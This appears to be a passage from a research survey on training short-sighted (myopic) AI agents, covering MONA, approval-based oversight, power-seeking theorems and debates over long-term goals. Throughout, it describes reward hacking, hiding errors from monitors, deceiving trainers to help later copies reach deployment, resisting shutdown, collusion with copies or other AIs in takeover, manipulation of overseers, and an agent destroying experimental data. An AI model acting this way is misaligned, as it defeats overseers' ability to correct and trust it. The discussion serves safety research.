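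The ban on using results doesn't have to cover an action's immediate effect. In the discussion under the *MONA* blog post, a commenter worried that the agent would learn actions that impressed its judges but achieved nothing. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, recommended that the overseer of an agent using a computer should see what each click does, which would prevent many simple mistakes. He added that an overseer who wrongly approved of opening a restaurant's menu could approve of going back on the next step, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still able to book a table.

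The condition also conflicts with a proposed remedy for flattery. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues suggested showing overseers the simulated consequences of an AI's advice before they rate it. This could expose advice that merely sounds pleasant, a single-step problem that MONA doesn't address, but it would also make approval depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the overseer's foresight separate from results and to deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging answers.

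### Approval from a trained model

The approval in the camera task came from a policy the researchers already knew was good. Nobody has such a policy for a difficult real task, so Heath tested whether a trained model could provide the approval instead. Heath reran the simpler, table-based version of the original experiment, then trained PPO agents with several kinds of approval, including exact, noisy and deliberately flawed approval.

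For the learned version, one simple statistical model estimated the probability that the agent would do the task as intended, and another the probability that it would cheat. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath acknowledges, the agent usually fails to push even one box into the hole, so it has little opportunity to block the camera and push in two. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task properly or start to cheat.

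The learned approval also relied on a model trained to predict cheating from labelled examples. MONA is supposed to do without such labels, since its main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise a cheat. Heath also didn't test approval based on completed or simulated tasks, where the original paper predicts that cheating will return.

### What the agent gives up

MONA usually lowers the reward that developers can see, almost by definition, since ordinary training maximises the total reward and MONA doesn't. The *MONA* blog post warns that the method "will often create a worse-looking agent" than ordinary training with the same feedback. A lower reward is a real loss if the reward measures what people want. In the programming task the reward didn't measure that, and the agent that earned less of it wrote better code.

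The agent can still become better than its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent does at least as well as one that imitates the expert perfectly. The trained agent can try actions that the expert wouldn't have thought of and keep those that get a higher rating. If the approval is based on the optimal value function, the agent reaches the joint optimum.

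But the overseer has to be able to recognise a good step. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. They understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer rating moves one at a time would have given it a low score, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move. Losing such moves in Go would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is unreliable, a high-scoring plan that the overseer can't understand might be brilliant or might be a cheat, and using MONA means giving up the brilliant plans to avoid the cheats.

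An agent could partly overcome this limit by explaining its steps. It might find a strategy no human would have invented and show the overseer why it should work. However, this also rewards explanations that are persuasive but wrong. One commenter on the blog post suggested that raters should mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and prefer a longer series of steps that each make sense. That would keep the agent's reasoning understandable but slow the agent down.

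Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. If a step is a week's work, MONA doesn't stop the agent from carrying out an elaborate cheat within it. If a step is a single click, the overseer may be unable to tell whether it helps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it.

Letting the agent optimise over a few steps can recover some performance, but the effect isn't always gradual. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends with −91. The paper uses an example with these totals to show why nobody can prove in general that a longer horizon brings more reward. Similarly,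 a short horizon doesn't rule out every multi-step cheat, since an agent may carry out the first part of one because that part looks good by itself.

Farquhar and colleagues published the method in January 2025 but advised against using it for the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

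Chatbot developers already use something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of single replies, because a reply gets no credit for what happens later in the conversation. This shows that one-step training on approval can work for large models, but a chatbot's reply is a much smaller task than a day of programming. *MONA*'s experiments with language models had only two steps, and Heath's follow-up used no language model at all. The original researchers said they had tried more realistic tasks early in the project, but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They expected that this had since become easier, but most of the core team had moved on to other projects.

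## Whether short-sighted agents can compete and whether they are safer

A developer who trains agents to optimise one step at a time gives up some performance in the hope of avoiding some dangers. If the agents are safe but much weaker, companies will still have a strong reason to build long-range planners. If the agents compete well but remain dangerous, the developer has gained little, so it is best to consider performance and safety separately.

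### The argument from unpredictability

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), consider the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own could take control away from people. They accept that somebody may build such an AI, but argue that it would have to be much more capable than opponents using powerful AIs with only short-term goals. They doubt that it would be.

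They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Increasing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal. They count winning a chess game as short-term, so their short-term AIs can still plan many moves ahead within a task.

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that the world is hard to predict. A weather model that uses an enormous amount of computation is far better than a simple rule at forecasting the next few days, but not at forecasting a particular day next year. They expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people over long periods, so that beyond some horizon extra intelligence would hardly improve on a rule of thumb.

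Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by an AI chief executive and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people could understand why and check whether it worked. The AI chief executive would do better only if it found strategies with no such explanation, like a chess sacrifice that makes sense only after a player works through thousands of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think chance events would ruin most such strategies, and that a sensible board wouldn't follow them blindly.

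Barak and Edelman infer from Swedish army entrance tests that the ability to process information matters less in jobs with long-range decisions. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, replied that the inference is weak because companies also select executives for experience and other skills, which lowers their average test score even if intelligence helps a great deal. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the article.

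Barak and Edelman also expected long-range training to be difficult. If an agent has a 10% chance of reaching a dead end at every step and is rewarded only after 50 steps, it will earn the reward in about 0.5% of attempts. This argument is much weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning to train most leading models. When Barak and Edelman wrote, the method had achieved little outside games. Still, the day-long programming tasks that agents now finish are short-term by their definition, so this progress doesn't refute their claim about strategies that take years.

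### Growth that doesn't average out

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied the idea of chaos. In some chaotic systems, such as the weather, the effect of today's conditions fades until only a long-run average remains. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling to such an average. If two firms start at the same size and grow by 7% and 5% a year, the faster one will be 76% larger after 30 years, even though nobody could have predicted the events along the way.

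Barak answered that relatively simple rules capture most of the predictable part of such trends, and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. The results on investing partly support this. An investor with logarithmic utility achieves the highest long-run growth rate by optimising one period at a time, so compound growth alone is no reason to plan ahead. But this no longer holds when changing her portfolio is expensive. A company that builds a factory or trains specialists also can't reverse its decision for free.

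Another commenter pointed out that the original claim is strong, because if even a vastly more intelligent machine could hardly run a company better than people do, people must already be close to the best possible performance. Edelman allows for some improvement, because he thinks people could get any benefit of greater intelligence from short-term AI advisers.

For that to work, people have to be able to tell their AIs what to do. Kosoy gave the example of people using short-term AIs to defend their computers against a long-term AI. Those people would have to define a successful defence, but a mathematical proof that a program is secure doesn't help if the attacker exploits a fault in the hardware. Barak thought hacking was fairly easy to define, because anyone can check whether an attack works. Kosoy conceded that hacking was a poor example but thought biological defences would be much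 harder to verify.

### Tasks that most favour planning ahead

Joint planning helps most clearly when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability, and the owner will learn which in a year. Building now earns an average profit of 20, so a greedy owner builds. An owner who waits will build only if the factory is worth 180, which earns an average of 40, or 36 if she discounts next year's profit by 10%. A local rule can make the right choice if it subtracts 36 from the profit of building now to account for losing the chance to wait, but calculating that amount requires looking ahead.

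Research programmes can go a long time without visible results. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog gave the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. It wasn't obvious that the approach would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. An overseer who rated each paper only by its immediate results might have stopped the work. But mathematicians could check each step of the proof without being able to invent it, so a short-sighted agent could do much of this kind of work if somebody else chose the direction.

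In a contest, an opponent can look for situations where a local rule goes wrong. The limits on loss from inaccurate value estimates describe the worst case, which an agent might rarely meet by chance but a clever opponent will try to create. Opponents also make the future harder to predict, which supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about elaborate plans. Planning should therefore help most in contests with clear rules and few surprises, such as chess, and its advantage is less certain in a war or a market.

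To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare a long-range AI with people who use equally advanced short-term AIs, on tasks whose results take months or years to judge. The business simulations with vending machines and coffee roasters compare AI agents only with one another or with fixed rules. Barak and Edelman would also have to account for the time people take to make decisions, since a planner that is no wiser but a thousand times faster could win. Their critics would need to find an advantage for long-range AI in areas that confer real power, and show that people with good advisers can't match it.

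### Building large projects from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks rather than a single mind with a goal. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits him with anticipating, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains how such services could carry out a large project. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and others criticise them. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers. Specialised systems then carry out separate tasks, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, while other systems watch for problems so that people can revise the plan. Space agencies work in much the same way and have reached the Moon without anyone understanding every detail of the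 spacecraft.

Drexler calls this an "agency architecture" and argues that it can use systems of any intelligence. A system that has to finish a limited task on time and within budget has reason to use fewer resources. He accepts that agents with persistent, unlimited goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but thinks developers can get the same capabilities without creating such agents.

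This arrangement still involves plenty of long-range planning, but the planning happens where people can compare the proposals and reject them. A system that carries out one task therefore doesn't need to consider the whole project.

Richard Ngo objected in 2019 that combining limited services into a competitive system would be harder than using a single, more general agent. Evidence from smaller problems suggests that the difficulty depends on how much the tasks affect one another. A robot that leaves a room by the nearest door may make the rest of its journey longer, and the best diagnosis model may work badly with a summary written by another model. But MAKER completed more than a million moves with separate calls, because each call received everything it needed. Teams of programming agents also did better than a single coordinator once they had a shared order of priority. Drexler's services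 should therefore compete best where people can describe exactly what each service must pass to the next.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that limited services would either be too weak to matter or include one general enough to bring back the whole problem of control. Drexler replied that even extremely intelligent systems would struggle to work together against people if developers gave them competing roles, trained them differently and restricted their communication, so his argument doesn't assume that their intelligence is limited.

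### How much safety research short-term systems could do

Short-sighted agents might be competitive enough if they can do the research that makes more ambitious systems safe, even if they lose to other systems elsewhere. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of this research doesn't require an AI with long-term goals. An AI could write a research paper, run a brief experiment, find bugs in a program, or test another system's security, and people could reward it soon after each task.

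Such an AI might help people reach a distant goal that they couldn't reach alone. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but can't think of a good plan. The AI wants only the immediate reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise a good next step, the AI gets the most reward by giving advice that leads to the billion dollars. It has to think about next year to give that advice, but it does so only because the person rewards it.

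A persuasive AI might exploit a careless overseer by suggesting plans that sound good but fail. Carlsmith notes that this is different from suggesting plans that would lead to an AI takeover. An AI that cares only about immediate approval has no reason to prefer takeover plans unless they happen to look better.

The approach works only if people can judge the research. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is a disappointing result for AI research, but they could at least recognise the poor quality. Some safety problems may be too difficult for people to check. Carlsmith discusses the view that safety requires a "pivotal act", a single action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and that only a superhuman long-range planner could carry it out. He gives this view less weight than its best-known supporters do, because people may be able to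 recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced.

People also want AIs to care about some distant consequences. A chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't explode for ten years, and an AI working on a short task shouldn't poison a city's water supply for the next century. The overseers of a short-sighted AI have to think about such consequences themselves. Carlsmith therefore expects developers to train AIs with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't require such goals.

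Forecasting may help overseers look ahead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a post in April 2026 on eliciting long-term forecasts from myopic AIs. Using the idea behind the Bellman equation, a developer might be able to do this by rewarding each month's forecast for matching the next month's, until the outcome is known. But if the AIs making later forecasts are dishonest, the earlier ones will learn to predict dishonest answers.

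### How the discount factor affects power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* offers the best-known mathematical support for the claim that long-range planners tend to acquire power. Alexander Turner and colleagues consider many possible reward functions and ask how well an optimal agent could do, on average, from each state. They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

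R is a reward function drawn at random, and V*_R(s) is the highest expected total reward from s under that function. The formula subtracts the reward in s, and the fraction at the front turns the remainder into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall. From the hall, it has to move to one of nine rooms and stay there forever. Every state, including being off, gives a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, while the hall has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

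The agent's discount factor γ determines how much these later options matter. At γ = 0, the agent compares being off only with the hall, so it stays on for half of all reward functions. In this example, that share is 50% + 40% × γ, which gives 70% at γ = 0.5, 86% at γ = 0.9, and approaches 90% as γ approaches 1. An agent that counts the distant future as much as the present accepts being off only if being off gives a higher reward than any of the nine rooms.

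Turner and colleagues prove similar results for environments with suitable symmetries. If any reward function's rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour keeping more options open as favour the alternative. When γ is close to 1, the relevant options are the situations the agent could stay in indefinitely.

A low discount factor helps only when the extra options come later. If the nine rooms were all one step away, a myopic agent would also avoid being off under 90% of reward functions. A short-sighted agent can therefore resist shutdown, but not for the sake of something it could do next year.

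The theorems also assume that every way of swapping the rewards counts equally, but developers train for particular behaviour. If they reward an agent for switching off on request, it doesn't matter that most other reward functions would favour staying on. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to many agents that don't choose optimally, but researchers still need experiments to find out how often training produces goals that favour power.

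### Harm that pays off at once

A short-sighted agent can still do serious harm. The agent that deleted the only copy of a long experiment when it ran out of disk space solved its immediate problem, but it might have kept the data if it had cared more about the future. A short horizon removes the incentive to prepare for later misconduct, but it also removes any reason to avoid later damage, unless the overseer's rating accounts for that damage.

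A myopic agent can also gain immediately by interfering with its overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme example of an agent that alters its overseer's brain chemistry to get higher approval. One remedy is to collect approval in a way that the action can't influence, but an overseer has to know something about an action to judge it. Suppose an agent wants to publish a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the novel may persuade the overseer, but without reading it they can't predict its effects well and may have to reject harmless novels too.

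Other people or AIs might also bribe a short-sighted agent. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that pursue reward or something else that training tends to reinforce, such as being deployed. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that such AIs often take so few resources to satisfy that someone who wants power could easily win them over. Thornley and MacAskill hope to pay risk-averse AIs for their cooperation, but anyone else who can pay them could do the same.

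### Planners made of short-sighted parts

A developer can build a long-range planner from components that each optimise a single step. One model could propose actions, another could predict their results over the next ten years, and a simple program could carry out the action with the best predicted results. None of the three would need a long-term goal, but together they would behave much like an agent that had one.

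A commenter described a similar case to Edelman, in which an agent's reward depended on the predicted long-term profit from its plan. The commenter called this a short-term goal because the reward came immediately. Edelman thought the agent was closer to a long-term agent. If the predictions were accurate and taking power from people would raise profits, the agent's plans would include doing so. Carlsmith agrees that it may be fairly easy to turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term optimiser.

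As a safeguard, Drexler proposes having other systems compete to find faults in the plans and having people choose among the plans. Christiano was fairly optimistic about such arrangements but warned that people might be unable to judge the arguments between the systems. He compared this problem to someone with no knowledge of software overseeing senior engineers at Amazon who care only about looking good today. The engineers could criticise each other's work, but the overseer might not know whom to believe.

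### Cooperation with copies and successors

Short-sighted agents might also act as if they cared about the future because they expect other agents to reason as they do. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose each agent expects its predecessor to have made the same choice it makes. Then it expects 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses the button and 0 if it doesn't, so it will leave the button alone.

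Leaving the button alone means giving up a reward now so that a later agent benefits. An AI that deceives its trainers could be making the same kind of trade, accepting a lower reward today to help a later copy reach deployment because it expects earlier copies to have done the same for it.

An agent's uncertainty about which step it is on can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, the expected penalty is larger than the 1 point it would gain. It therefore doesn't press the button, even though it cares only about its immediate reward.

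*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent would always press the button and assume it knows which step it is on. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action causes, meets most of the requirements. However, an agent using it might see an advantage in changing itself into one that cooperates.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may discourage such cooperation by itself. A commenter on the post argued that training which reinforces individual actions rewards an agent for betraying its copies, if it gets the chance during training. Developers who instead keep the agents that did best over a whole series of episodes may reward cooperation between episodes. They can therefore reduce this risk partly by how they select agents, although this helps less with an agent that is unsure whether it is in training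 or deployment.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) raises a more speculative possibility. An AI that values rewards whenever they arrive might help other AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards. Training such an AI only on brief tasks wouldn't remove the danger, because it would still value rewards that arrive after a task ends.

### Long-range goals from short-range training

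Barak and Edelman argue that training on short-term objectives should normally produce short-term behaviour. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next piece of text. If GPT-3 had been optimizing the predictability of its whole output, it could have written "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would have been bad predictions, but every later one would have been easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training scored each prediction separately against human-written text.

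Christiano accepted that AIs would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks and that deliberately focusing on such tasks could postpone the worst dangers. His main objection was that AIs could develop long-term goals even if nobody needed them for planning, and he described two ways this could happen.

In the first, developers lengthen the horizon by accident. Suppose a company rewards an AI for software that seems to work well in the first hour, and the AI learns to hide errors from the monitoring system. A month later, the company discovers this and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to hide errors well enough that nobody notices within a month. If the company keeps correcting whatever it finds later, it could end up selecting for AIs that plan further and further ahead to avoid being caught. In 2022, Christiano guessed that there was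 about a 40% chance of such tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same training methods. Training against later discoveries was only one possible response, and he considered it a very bad one.

Edelman replied that an AI would find it very hard to hide its tampering perfectly, and that companies would act because the failures would cost them money. Christiano agreed that companies would notice some failures, but thought they might remove the visible ones without fixing the cause.

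The other way involves an AI that acquires a long-term goal early in training, perhaps by chance. If it understands that training can change its goals, it has a reason to perform well on every task until it is deployed. Christiano pointed out that many long-term goals would lead to this behaviour, whereas only a narrow range of short-term goals would. Short-term rewards could therefore reinforce a long-term planner, and nobody could identify it from its behaviour in training. He estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious and stubborn problem.

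Edelman considered the story plausible but speculative. An AI with a suitable short-term goal can learn good habits over millions of tasks, while one with a distant goal has to work out each time that doing the task well serves that goal. The short-term AI might therefore perform better, so training would favour it. Edelman also noted that long-term goals would have to arise almost every time to refute the claim that people can have powerful short-term AIs. But a developer who can't tell the two kinds apart might still choose the wrong one.

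A long-term goal might also appear after training. Redwood Research describes how one copy of an AI could adopt an ambitious goal while working on a difficult task and pass it to other copies through shared memory. The goal would need to arise only once, so giving a model permanent memory can extend the effects of a single unusual episode, even if the developer trained the model on short tasks.

Researchers could test for such concerns by offering a trained model a version of the button that gives a small reward now and causes a larger loss in a later episode. If the model usually presses it, that would be some evidence that the model is short-sighted, although a capable deceiver might recognise the test. Developers would also have to repeat the test with the memory, tools and other agents the model will have once deployed. Critics of short-sighted training could make their case much stronger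 by training a model only on short tasks and showing that it gives up rewards to influence later tasks.
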